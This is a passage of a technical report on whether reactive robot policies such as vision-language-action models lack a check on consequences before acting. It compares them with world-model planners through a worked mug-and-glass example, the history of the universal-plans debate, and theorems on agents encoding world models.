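# Reactive policies and predictive planning in embodied AI: does a policy that maps observations to actions lack a check on consequences?

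## What it means to react, to predict and to check a consequence

An autonomous robot has to turn sensor readings into motor commands, usually many times a second. Roboticists call the rule that does this a policy, and it is now usually a neural network. A reactive policy computes the next action directly from the robot's observations and instructions. A predictive planner estimates what an action would lead to and judges that outcome before the robot moves. Engineers have argued over which to use since the first mobile robots, and the debate has resumed because the large networks that now run many research robots are mostly reactive.

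In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, Yann LeCun, a professor of computer science at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, argued against agents that only react. His *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) contrasts two kinds of agent under the heading "Two ways to build an agentic system". The first maps a state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The second uses a world model to predict what its actions would do, and searches for actions that accomplish the task. He labelled them System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast habit and slow deliberation. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in the lecture that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, that this is "a very bad way to produce an action", and that "it might be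 dangerous".

LeCun's claim on that slide was about agents built on large language models (LLMs), not robots. Extending it to robots requires a small inference, since many robot policies start from a language model that also takes images. He also has a stake in the answer, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build the planning kind. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he called current LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and said that planners with guardrail objectives (penalties on dangerous predicted outcomes) "will not knowingly produce" dangerous actions. The word "knowingly" limits that promise, because the guardrail can't rule out a danger that the world model fails to predict.

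### Policies, world models and inverse dynamics

A policy, written π(a | o, instruction), gives the probability of each action a given the robot's observation o and an instruction. For example, given a view of the kitchen and the request "bring me the mug", it assigns a probability to each possible movement. The policy is a distribution because there is usually more than one sensible way to move.

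The policies at issue are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make a VLA by further training a network, already pretrained on images and text from the web, to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace VLAs back to RT-2, which represented robot actions as text tokens so that a vision-language model could output them like words. A typical VLA takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings. Most use only the current inputs and have no memory of earlier ones.

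The policy normally outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again. A network with several billion parameters may produce an output only a few times a second, while the motors need commands tens of times a second, so each output supplies several commands.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mostly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control while the robots record their observations and actions. For π0, a VLA, these recordings totalled about 10,000 hours. An optimiser adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable given the observations and the instruction, by minimising the average of −log π(a | o, instruction) over the recordings. This formula has no term for an action's consequences, so a demonstration in which water was spilled on the table counts as much as a clean one, unless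 someone deletes it.

Imitation is the default training method, but some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the robot's own successes and failures shape the policy. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method, RECAP, which trains a value function (an estimate of how well things will go) on demonstrations, autonomous attempts and expert corrections. It then trains the policy with a label for how much better than expected each action turned out. On the hardest task, the robots' throughput more than doubled and their failure rate roughly halved. Consequences shaped that policy during training, but at run time the robot still executes the network's output without testing it first.

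A world model instead predicts what an action will lead to. It is a conditional probability p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that the prediction can take many forms, from full camera images to object positions or a compact list of learned features. The paper also stresses that a world model does not control anything by itself. It needs another component to propose actions and a rule for choosing among them.

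Given an observation and a later one, an inverse dynamics model q(a | o, o′) estimates which action led from the first to the second. It is not nearly equivalent to a world model, although the two look closely related and people treat them as if they were. A small numerical example shows why.

### A mug beside a glass

In the rest of this report, a consequence check has three parts. The system predicts what a specific candidate action would do, judges the predicted outcome, and can choose another action or stop the robot based on that judgement. It does all of this at run time, before the robot moves.

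In an invented example, a robot has to fetch a mug that stands beside a full glass of water, and it has three candidate reaches. For each reach, a world model predicts its progress towards the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its probability of spilling the water. The judgement is a formula: progress minus 5 times the spill probability.

| Candidate reach | Progress | Spill probability | Score |
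|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the mug | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.6 |
| Wide, around the glass | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Short, stopping early | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

The check selects the wide reach. A policy that copies the most common reach in its demonstrations may well output the straight one, because people who aren't thinking about the glass reach straight for the mug.

Each part of the check can fail separately. The prediction fails if the world model underestimates the spill risk of the straight reach. Once the predicted spill probability drops below 0.04, the straight reach scores above 0.7 and is chosen despite the real risk. Even with a perfect prediction, the judgement fails if it uses too low a penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 instead of 5, the straight reach scores 0.81 and the wide one 0.79. The last part fails if the only candidates are three versions of the straight reach, because an accurate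 prediction and a sensible penalty can then only select the least bad of them, unless the check can also stop the robot.

### Why an imagined future is not yet a check

Many recent robot systems predict the future but don't check the consequences of their actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) represents three designs as chains, where H is the history of what the robot has observed, A is an action and Y is a future outcome.

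| Design | Chain | What the prediction is about |
|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | H → A | No explicit prediction |
| Imagine, then act | H → Y → A | What usually happens next in demonstrations like this |
| Test a candidate | (H, A) → Y → verdict | What this particular action would do |

In the imagine-then-act design, a video generator shows how the task should unfold, and an inverse dynamics model works out which action would produce that result. The system generates the video before it chooses an action, so no prediction takes a specific action as its input, and the system never checks what the chosen action would lead to.

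The mug example shows what goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 people demonstrated the task next to the glass. Of these, 700 took the straight reach and spilled 210 times, while 300 took the wide reach and spilled 6 times. Nobody tried the short reach. Suppose also that the video generator works perfectly and produces a video of a clean grasp with the glass still upright. The inverse dynamics model then has to infer which reach goes with a clean grasp. Of the 784 clean grasps in the data, 490 came from the straight reach, so the model assigns that reach a probability of 62.5%, even though it spills 30% of the time.

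The inverse dynamics model correctly estimates which action people usually took when things turned out this way, but that estimate mixes what an action does with how often people chose it. Yu derives the general result that the inverse model is a Bayesian posterior with the demonstrators' habits as the prior. If the generator samples futures in their true proportions, including spills, the two stages together reproduce the demonstrators' behavior exactly. In the example, they choose the straight reach 70% of the time, the same as a direct policy that copied the demonstrators. Deleting the demonstrations that ended in spills before training gives a direct policy the 62.5% figure, so this filtering helps, but less than one might hope.

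Yu proves two results that generalise the example. Any imagine-then-act controller has a direct policy with identical behaviour, so imagining the future does not expand what a robot could in principle do. With ideal training on the same demonstrations, both designs also converge on the demonstrators' distribution of actions. Yu then calculates how much accuracy a future predictor loses by not taking the action as an input. In the mug example, such a predictor can only predict the average, a 21.6% chance of a spill, which is wrong for all three reaches. A larger network would not help, because the smallest achievable error equals the information that the action provides about the outcome. For the two demonstrated reaches in their demonstrated proportions, this is about 0.09 bits.

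Yu notes that these theorems apply to idealised learners with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and networks that can represent anything. Real robots have none of these, and an imagine-then-act system may learn faster or cope better with new scenes because its video generator was trained on far more footage than any robot has recorded. The equivalence also does not cover systems that pick the single most probable future or rank several futures with a separate scorer. Imagining may therefore still be useful, but the theorems show that success gained by imagining is not evidence that the robot compared its options.

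### World-action models, and the same network used two ways

The confusion arises most easily with world-action models (WAMs), policies that learn to predict future observations together with actions and are often built on a video generator. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four groups. The first generates a future video and then infers the action. The second passes the generator's internal features to an action network without finishing the video. The third generates video and action jointly. The fourth uses video prediction only as an extra training task, so the video branch can be removed before deployment. Zhang and colleagues define a WAM's actions as tied to observation prediction "during inference", which is hard to reconcile with the fourth group, and they accept that a WAM need not contain a separate world model when it runs.

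They also write that a WAM, unlike a VLA, explicitly reasons about how actions transform the world. On Yu's analysis, this is not true of all WAMs. In ordinary use, models in all four groups output one action without considering alternatives, and only those in the first and third groups also generate a finished picture of the future. By the definition used here, models run this way are reactive policies, even if they generate detailed video. The generated future may also not match the action. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) examines whether a WAM's generated future fits the accompanying action sequence. It treats this as a separate question from whether the future looks plausible, since a convincing video can accompany an action that would not produce it.

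Developers disagree about whether it is worth generating a picture of the predicted future. *Bind-WAM* (2026) lists several approaches. One model, Fast-WAM, trains on video but skips future prediction on the deployed robot. Other models predict selectively. Bind-WAM does so when the network's estimate of which object the instruction refers to is uncertain. This rule determines when the model predicts the future but doesn't specify how to choose among several actions.

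A WAM can serve as a check if its predictions are used to choose between actions. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) describes sampling several actions from the same state, comparing the outcomes predicted with them, and executing the action whose outcome looks best. The study found that better alternatives existed in relatively few decisions, and that the scores it tested for identifying them recovered little of the available improvement.

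*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one network both to predict the next state in a compact feature space and to generate actions. After training, the network can run as a direct policy, or it can sample actions, predict where each leads and use the predictions to plan. When planning, it succeeded on 89.7% of contact-rich tasks, against 28.6% for earlier planners of its type. Both figures are for planners, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the check itself contributed. LeWAM does show that whether a robot checks consequences depends on what its program does between the observation and the movement, which can't be determined from the architecture.

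*EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reacts, predicts and checks consequences. Plausible proposals from one policy can have different consequences. When placing an object, for example, a small difference in the release position can decide whether it lands where it should. In this system, a frozen policy proposes five candidate actions, and three separately trained predictors estimate what each would do and score it. A selection rule then chooses which one the robot executes, based on the combined scores, how much the predictors disagree and how each alternative compares with the policy's first proposal. Performance rose slightly, from 76.28% to 78.64% on one simulated benchmark, from 33.94% to 36.83% on another and from 77.10% to 77.90% on a third. The rule must choose one of the five candidates, even if all of them are bad.

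The definition has some border cases, several of which Wang and colleagues mention among related methods. V-GPS ranks a policy's candidate actions with a value function and never predicts a future state. It still counts as a check here, because the value function gives each candidate a single number that estimates how things will turn out after it. KeyStone chooses among candidates by how well they agree with one another geometrically, which does not count because it involves no estimate of consequences. A VLA that writes out a plan in words before it moves does not count either, unless the words predict what a particular action would do and a bad prediction can stop that action.

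Predicted consequences can also influence an agent through training alone. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares two methods for software agents that illustrate the difference. In WMA, a world model predicts the next observation for each candidate action, a value model scores each prediction, and the agent executes the action with the best score. In WM-PPO, the predicted consequences serve as a training signal, and after training the policy acts alone, without checking the consequences of its actions first.

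### What a check has to learn that imitation does not

Demonstrations are a poor source for the spill probabilities in the mug table. Nobody demonstrated the short reach, so the recordings contain nothing about it. A world model trained on them will still output a spill probability for that reach, but only as a guess.

Even when an action appears often in the data, its record can be misleading. Suppose the demonstrators used the wide reach mainly when the glass was full to the brim, and the robot's camera cannot see the water level. The wide reach would then look riskier in the data than it is, because people used it in the dangerous cases. The recorded frequency of spills after a wide reach is therefore not the probability of a spill if the robot were to choose the wide reach now. Statisticians write that probability as P(Y | H, do(A = a)), where "do" means that somebody sets the action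 from outside. LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention, so it has to estimate this probability, which is harder than estimating the recorded frequency.

Yu gives a minimal example. Demonstrators always take one action, which earns 1/2. A second action, which nobody tries, earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The demonstrations look the same in both worlds, so a learner that sees only them must behave the same in both. Whatever it does, it falls short of the best choice by at least 1/4 in one of the two worlds, and copying the demonstrators falls short by 1/2 in the worse case. A single trial of the second action reveals which world the learner is in and removes the loss. This is a toy example built to make the point, but its practical lesson seems right. Checking consequences requires data that imitation can do without, namely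 failures, variations, and attempts at things no sensible demonstrator would do. Collecting such data is safe enough around a glass of water but riskier around a person.

### From Shakey to the hybrids

The first well-known mobile robots were planners. Shakey, which SRI built in the late 1960s, moved between rooms and pushed blocks. A computer analysed its camera images and merged the results into a logical description of the world. A program called STRIPS used that description to search for a sequence of actions, which the robot then carried out. This sense-plan-act cycle dominated robotics until about 1985. Shakey worked, but its rooms were bare and carefully lit, with dark rubber baseboards so the camera could find where the wall met the floor, and its blocks had a different colour on each face.

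Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, attributed most of this success to the setting. He argued that no vision system could build such a complete internal model in an ordinary office, and that a robot did not need one. His subsumption architecture of 1986 stacked simple behaviours in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors without a central model of the world. He cited as an example the road-following vehicles that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the 1980s. The first programs reconstructed the road in three dimensions and planned a path along it, but they failed because the reconstructions were often absurd. Two teams then got their vehicles to drive by dropping the reconstruction, finding the road region in the camera image and steering to stay on it.

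Brooks objected to the common view that he wanted no internal models of any kind. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrows the title of his best-known paper, quotes him on how often critics took that paper to be "advocating absolutely no representation". His strongest evidence was about perception. The road programs failed because they could not work out where the road was, a problem that comes before predicting what an action would do. Today's learned world models avoid some of this difficulty because they predict compact features and need no complete map, and LeCun too insists that a world model should not simulate everything. The part of Brooks's case that still holds is the warning that a planner with a bad model can do worse than a robot with none.

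Most robot builders combined reaction with planning. Ronald Arkin's AuRA at Georgia Tech and Erann Gat's ATLANTIS at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory paired fast reactive control with slower deliberation, and R. James Firby's three-layer architecture added a middle layer to carry out plans. The pattern has returned in current VLAs. Kadam and Parsa describe "dual-system" models that pair a slow vision-language network, which its developers call System 2, with a fast action network called System 1. LeCun uses the same terms with a different meaning. In the dual-system models, the slow network passes a summary of the scene to the fast one, but it does not predict what a candidate action would do or veto the action.

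### Feedback comes after the action

A natural defence of reactive policies is that they take account of consequences just after acting. The robot moves, the camera records the result, and the policy uses it to choose the next action. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organised around this loop, in which each new observation is evidence of what the last action did. The loop corrects errors that no model would have predicted. Acting can also provide information, as when a small push reveals how an object responds to force. If the robot's hand drifts towards the glass, a policy that receives a new observation soon enough can steer it away.

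Feedback still differs from a check because it arrives after the action, when the consequence may be impossible to undo. Once the glass has tipped, the next observation can only show that the table is wet. Gao and colleagues list the same problem among the basic difficulties of physical work, since a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which the original plan cannot continue. Action chunks lengthen the delay before the policy can respond. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 commands a second lasts one second, and if the robot executes the whole chunk before it queries the policy again, the policy cannot correct the robot's movement during that second.

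Some systems use predictions in the feedback loop. VLA-Corrector, which Wang and colleagues also discuss, compares what the robot observes during a chunk of actions with what a learned model predicted, and interrupts the chunk when the two diverge. This catches surprises early, but it would miss a spill that the model correctly predicted, because it checks for mismatches and not for bad outcomes. In model-predictive control, an older engineering method that combines planning with feedback, the controller plans a short sequence of actions with a world model, executes the first part, observes the result and plans again.

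### Two claims in one

LeCun's lecture does not distinguish between two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that a reactive policy's network contains no information about what the robot's actions do. The lecture's phrase "no way to imagine the effect of actions" comes close to this claim. The weak claim is that a reactive policy does not check consequences before acting, whatever information its network may contain.

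The strong claim does not follow from the weak one. Suppose the mug robot's policy practises many times, with a penalty for every spill. It may learn to go around the glass every time. It would not predict or compare anything at run time, but an onlooker could not tell it from the planner. Yu points out more generally that all three designs end up as mappings from histories to actions, so behaviour alone cannot tell them apart in familiar situations. Whether trained networks carry information about consequences is a question for both theory and experiment. There is a proof that sufficiently capable policies must encode a world model, and researchers can also examine the networks' internals in experiments.

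The weak claim is true of every reactive policy by definition, so it tells us little on its own. A robot with a reactive policy can still have a check, because engineers can add one around the policy without changing the network. The open question is how much worse a robot performs without the check. In the mug example, leaving it out raises the chance of a spill from 2% to 30%, because the policy has not learned to reach around the glass. If it had, the check would approve the wide reach every time and only add some delay.

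## What theory says a capable policy must know

A reactive policy can do as well as any planner in a fixed environment whose state is fully visible. This is a standard result about Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind most of the theory in this area. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the policy doesn't need the history. Zhu (2026) states in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a policy can rely on the state and the task alone if the environment is fixed and known and the state is fully visible. If the task has a deadline, the best action may also depend on the time left.

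An engineer can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. With t steps left, it is the action that maximises

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the highest total reward the robot can expect from s′ in the remaining t − 1 steps. This is the same kind of calculation as a consequence check, except that the engineer does it once for every state, before deployment, and the robot only looks up the answer.

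### A precomputed rule and what breaks it

Zhu's classical example is the linear-quadratic regulator, a controller for systems in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and command, and the penalty to be minimised is quadratic. The best command is the state multiplied by a gain that the engineer calculates beforehand. In an invented case, a robot's hand is s centimetres from its target, a command a shifts it by a centimetres, and the penalty for each step is s² + a². For a long task, the optimal rule settles at a = −0.618s. A hand 10 cm away gets a command of −6.18 cm, which leaves it 3.82 cm from the target. The controller does one multiplication per step, without predicting outcomes or comparing commands, and no planner can achieve a lower total penalty.

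Suppose a technician fits motors that are four times as strong. The same command now moves the hand 24.7 cm, so it overshoots to 14.7 cm on the far side. The next step takes it to 21.7 cm on the near side, and it swings wider with every step. The correct gain has dropped to 0.236. A planner with an updated model would find that value, but one still using the old model would make the same mistake as the stored rule.

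Changing the goal harms the rule's performance less. If the penalty on large commands rises tenfold, the best gain falls to 0.27, and the old rule still reaches the target but uses more effort than necessary. A VLA can respond to a new goal given in its instruction if training prepared it for that goal.

Hidden state is a different problem, because the current observation no longer determines the best action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example in which two states look identical, but reaching the target requires a different action in each. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches the target. A policy that picks its actions at random eventually does. VLAs without memory are vulnerable to this problem.

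A controller that can't observe the full state usually keeps a running estimate of it. At each step it uses a model to predict how its last action changed the state, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, Zhu notes, the optimal controller multiplies this estimate by the same gain it would use if it could observe the state directly. This controller runs a world model at every step but makes no consequence check, because it only predicts the result of the action it has just taken and never compares candidate actions.

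Memory also helps a policy adapt when the dynamics change. Past transitions contain information about how the environment behaves, so a policy that takes in the last few observations and commands could detect the stronger motors from the first overshoot and respond with smaller commands. It would have to learn this in training, for instance with motors of many strengths.

### The argument over universal plans

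A robot that relies on reactions chosen in advance has to store them. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed that a program could compute these reactions automatically. Schoppers's planner took a goal but no particular starting point, and produced a "universal plan" that specified a reaction to every anticipated situation.

Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a plan would be far too large. A robot with n independent on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, or about a trillion for 40 sensors. If the number of on-off actuators is a, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. Ginsberg showed that g logic gates can form at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits, so g must be on the order of 2ⁿ for there to be as many circuits as plans. Approximating the actions doesn't help, since a circuit that only decides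 whether to act at all still needs about that many gates.

The count shows that most universal plans are huge, but not whether the useful ones are. Ginsberg argued that they often are, using a toy problem in which nine lettered blocks must be stacked to spell "fruitcake" from any of more than 362,880 starting arrangements. He also discussed Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps knocking the blocks about. A person might respond by carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that an agent had "to look, to think, and only then to leap". He accepted stored reactions for locomotion and video games, and he didn't dispute that one could plan ahead for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

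*AI Magazine* printed Ginsberg's article in 1989 (Vol. 10, No. 4) with two replies and his answer to them. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a largely reactive system, Blockhead, that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. According to Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Schoppers's defence rested largely on the observation that planning problems have structure, which a compact plan can exploit.

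Jonsson and Bäckström thought that neither side had settled the matter rigorously. In 1996 they proved that some families of problems have no universal plan that is both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem. The result holds even if the plan only has to reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable. The proof translates logical formulas into planning problems, so that the goal is reachable exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A small, fast universal plan would then give a quick way to solve a class of problems that nobody expects to be solvable quickly.

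The task is easy if the policy can be either very large or slow. An enormous decision tree can select actions quickly. A small program can search for a shortest plan at every step and output only the plan's first action, though this may take a long time. Jonsson and Bäckström also count this program as a universal plan because, from the outside, it is a function from states to actions. It differs from the decision tree in when the computation happens.

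A neural network policy is a compressed version of such a table. Ginsberg's count does not transfer directly to a robot with a camera, because he assumed that sensors are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The 1996 proof doesn't need that assumption, and it rules out a compact, fast network that is right about every problem in one of the hard families. It doesn't show that fetching mugs belongs to such a family, and most household tasks probably have enough structure for Schoppers's defence to work.

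### Competence over many goals

A policy that exploits structure instead of storing separate answers presumably contains some information about how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input.

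The goals are built from simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such conditions, to be met in order, has depth n. Goals can also be joined with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It does well only if it judges which option is more likely to succeed.

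The theorem measures competence with a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time. Given such an agent, anyone who can query its policy can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

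√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound gives these values:

| Depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The top right entry is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 for any probability is never off by more than 0.5. Further down the table, we can recover a fairly accurate model even from an agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, because maintaining that rate over a thousand sub-goals takes a lot of knowledge.

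The recovered model can miss rare events. In the mug example, the wide reach spills the water 2% of the time. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound allows an error of 2.1 percentage points, so the recovered model might contain no spills. To reduce the error to half a percentage point, the agent would have to be competent at goals about 1,700 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn improbable transitions. This is a problem for safety because most serious accidents are improbable transitions.

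### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses either-or goals that force the agent to bet on an outcome. Suppose the mug robot can refill the glass itself, so that it can repeat the straight reach, which spills 30% of the time. A researcher gives it this goal: press the green button and then spill at most k times in ten straight reaches, or press the red button and then spill more than k times. The robot has to press one of the buttons first, and a competent robot presses the one with the better odds. The number of spills in ten reaches follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

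| k | At most k spills (green) | More than k spills (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The robot switches from red to green at k = 3, and dividing 3 by 10 recovers the spill probability of 0.3. The researcher needs to see only the first button press, not any of the reaches.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how wrong it can be. With δ = 0.1, it may press the worse button only when that button's chance is at least 90% of the better one's, which no row of the table satisfies. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a spill probability of 0.30 from one of 0.33, and a finer estimate takes more attempts and therefore deeper goals. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button press adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

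The theorem's condition is also less demanding than it looks, because the proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of such goals, about as many as there are attempts.

### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. An extraction algorithm then queried the agents with goals of increasing depth and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. The mean error fell with both experience and depth:

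| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 100, further questions barely improved the recovered model. The remaining error presumably came from what the agents had not learned, which more questions cannot fix. Every group of agents also failed completely at some goals. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply, because it has to hold for the worst goal, but the method still recovered a good model on average.

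The agents in the experiment were planners that each built a model from a random walk and used it to choose actions. The extraction algorithm used only those choices, so the results show that it can recover a model from behaviour. They don't show that a network trained without a model, as most VLAs are, ends up containing one, so for such networks the argument rests on the proof alone.

### Goals that are only one step away

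At a depth of n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that a different proof would not fix this for goals the agent must achieve with its next step. An agent can be optimal for all such goals even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

This is because an agent with one step to go only needs to rank its actions. To avoid a spill on the next movement, the robot has to know that the wide reach is safer than the straight one, but not whether the probabilities of a spill are 2% and 30% or 0.1% and 0.2%. The proof uses the extreme case of a world where all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any values for them. For longer goals, the agent has to compare chains of uncertain steps, and a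 ranking of single actions isn't enough to do that.

Depth counts sub-goals, not motor commands. "Pick up the mug" may take hundreds of commands but has a depth of one, and the first theorem gives no useful bound for an agent that can only do tasks like this. The second theorem does not cover this task either, because the goal needn't be reached at the very next step. Tidying a kitchen in ten ordered stages has a depth of ten, and the first theorem's bound is still loose at that depth.

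### Random policies and hidden states

Real policies often choose at random among sensible movements, and robots rarely see the full state of a room. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases. The extension requires a random policy to have a failure rate below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin over every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The new bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, it allows an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for deterministic agents. Cifuentes also strengthens the original result for deterministic agents by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model.

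The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to imply that a blind agent must know its world. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states and set no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so it only has to get the opening bet right. It may even achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without a model. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. A robot in a kitchen has limited time and can't wander until it happens to succeed, so the extension is less relevant to robotics than its title suggests.

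### From small worlds to robots

Applying the theorem to a robot policy requires a value of δ, which the usual benchmarks don't supply. A reported success rate of 77% is an average over a set of tasks, whereas the theorem requires a guarantee for each goal, relative to the best any agent could do. These goals are long and include unusual alternatives such as "spill more than three times". The experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough, but it covered only planners in a world with 20 states.

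Imperfect policies may also be unable to keep up their performance as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and the goal violates that bound on some sufficiently deep goal, unless the policy is optimal. Small errors on individual steps compound in long tasks, a problem also studied in imitation learning theory. The agents in the bottom rows of the first table therefore may not exist.

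Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, an accurate estimate of that transition can be recovered from its behaviour, even if it is wrong about others. They tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent found near-optimal routes when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. This seems a more realistic picture of a trained robot, which may know a lot about the movements it relies on and little about the rest. But the test needs a reliable estimate of the true probability, so engineers can use it to confirm what an agent knows but not to discover facts they lack. The agents in this study were also planners.

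The original theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails when a robot shatters a glass, because the robot can't return to the state in which the glass was whole. The proof needs the assumption because it depends on repeating an action many times and getting back to the start after each attempt. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about irreversible outcomes, which include the worst accidents and are where a check before acting would be most useful.

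It also does not cover changes in the environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt does, and a LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. If an agent keeps control of its objective despite many kinds of disturbance, it must have learned what influences the objective, what influences those influences, and so on. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. A robot might learn that a tilted glass and a wet table appear together without learning which causes the other. It could then predict both in a familiar kitchen, but not what happens once somebody glues the glass upright.

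### Encoding a model and using it

Even if a robot policy met all the conditions, the theorem would prove only that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The word "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, is easily misread as a claim about planning.

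The hand controller illustrates the distinction. Its gain K depends on the motor strength B, the distance that one unit of command moves the hand. With the costs used above, B = 1/K − K. A gain of 0.618 gives 1.618 − 0.618 = 1, and a gain of 0.236 gives 4.236 − 0.236 = 4. Anyone who knows the controller's goal can therefore use its gain to calculate exactly how far a command moves the hand. The controller encodes this information perfectly, even though it only multiplies its input by K.

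This refutes the strong claim as a general principle. A reactive policy can contain information about the effects of its actions, and must contain it if the policy is competent enough at long-horizon goals. Nobody has shown that a VLA satisfies the theorem's conditions, so whether a particular VLA contains such information, and how much, remains open. A failed test wouldn't settle the question, because an agent can have an accurate model of its world and still plan badly. Researchers can look for the information directly by probing a network's internal activity.

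Richens and colleagues present the result as a reason to build explicit world models. They argue that the main attraction of doing without one was to avoid the difficulty of learning it, and a general agent can't avoid that difficulty. This supports LeCun's research programme. But the result also undercuts his claim that agents that merely map states to actions have no way to imagine effects, since the policy may already contain the necessary information.

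If so, engineers might extract the model and build a check from it. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to make agents safer, but their method estimates one probability at a time. Even the 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and a kitchen has far more. A check built this way would also miss errors caused by gaps in the policy's own knowledge.

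The weak claim still holds, because even a perfect encoded model is not a check unless something consults it before the robot moves. The theorem also measures competence only against the goal the agent receives. A policy that meets the theorem's conditions would reach around the glass if told to bring the mug without spilling the water. If told only to bring the mug, it could reach straight for it and still count as fully competent, even though the straight reach's 30% chance of a spill can be recovered from the policy. A consequence check with a standing penalty for spills would reject the straight reach under either instruction.

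## How errors grow when a robot imitates and when it plans

A robot that knows a lot about the world can still be slightly wrong at each step, and these small errors can grow over a long task. An imitating policy's mistakes lead it into situations that its demonstrations never covered. In a planner, errors accumulate in the predictions, and the search then favours actions whose outcomes the planner overrates.

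### Why one mistake leads to more

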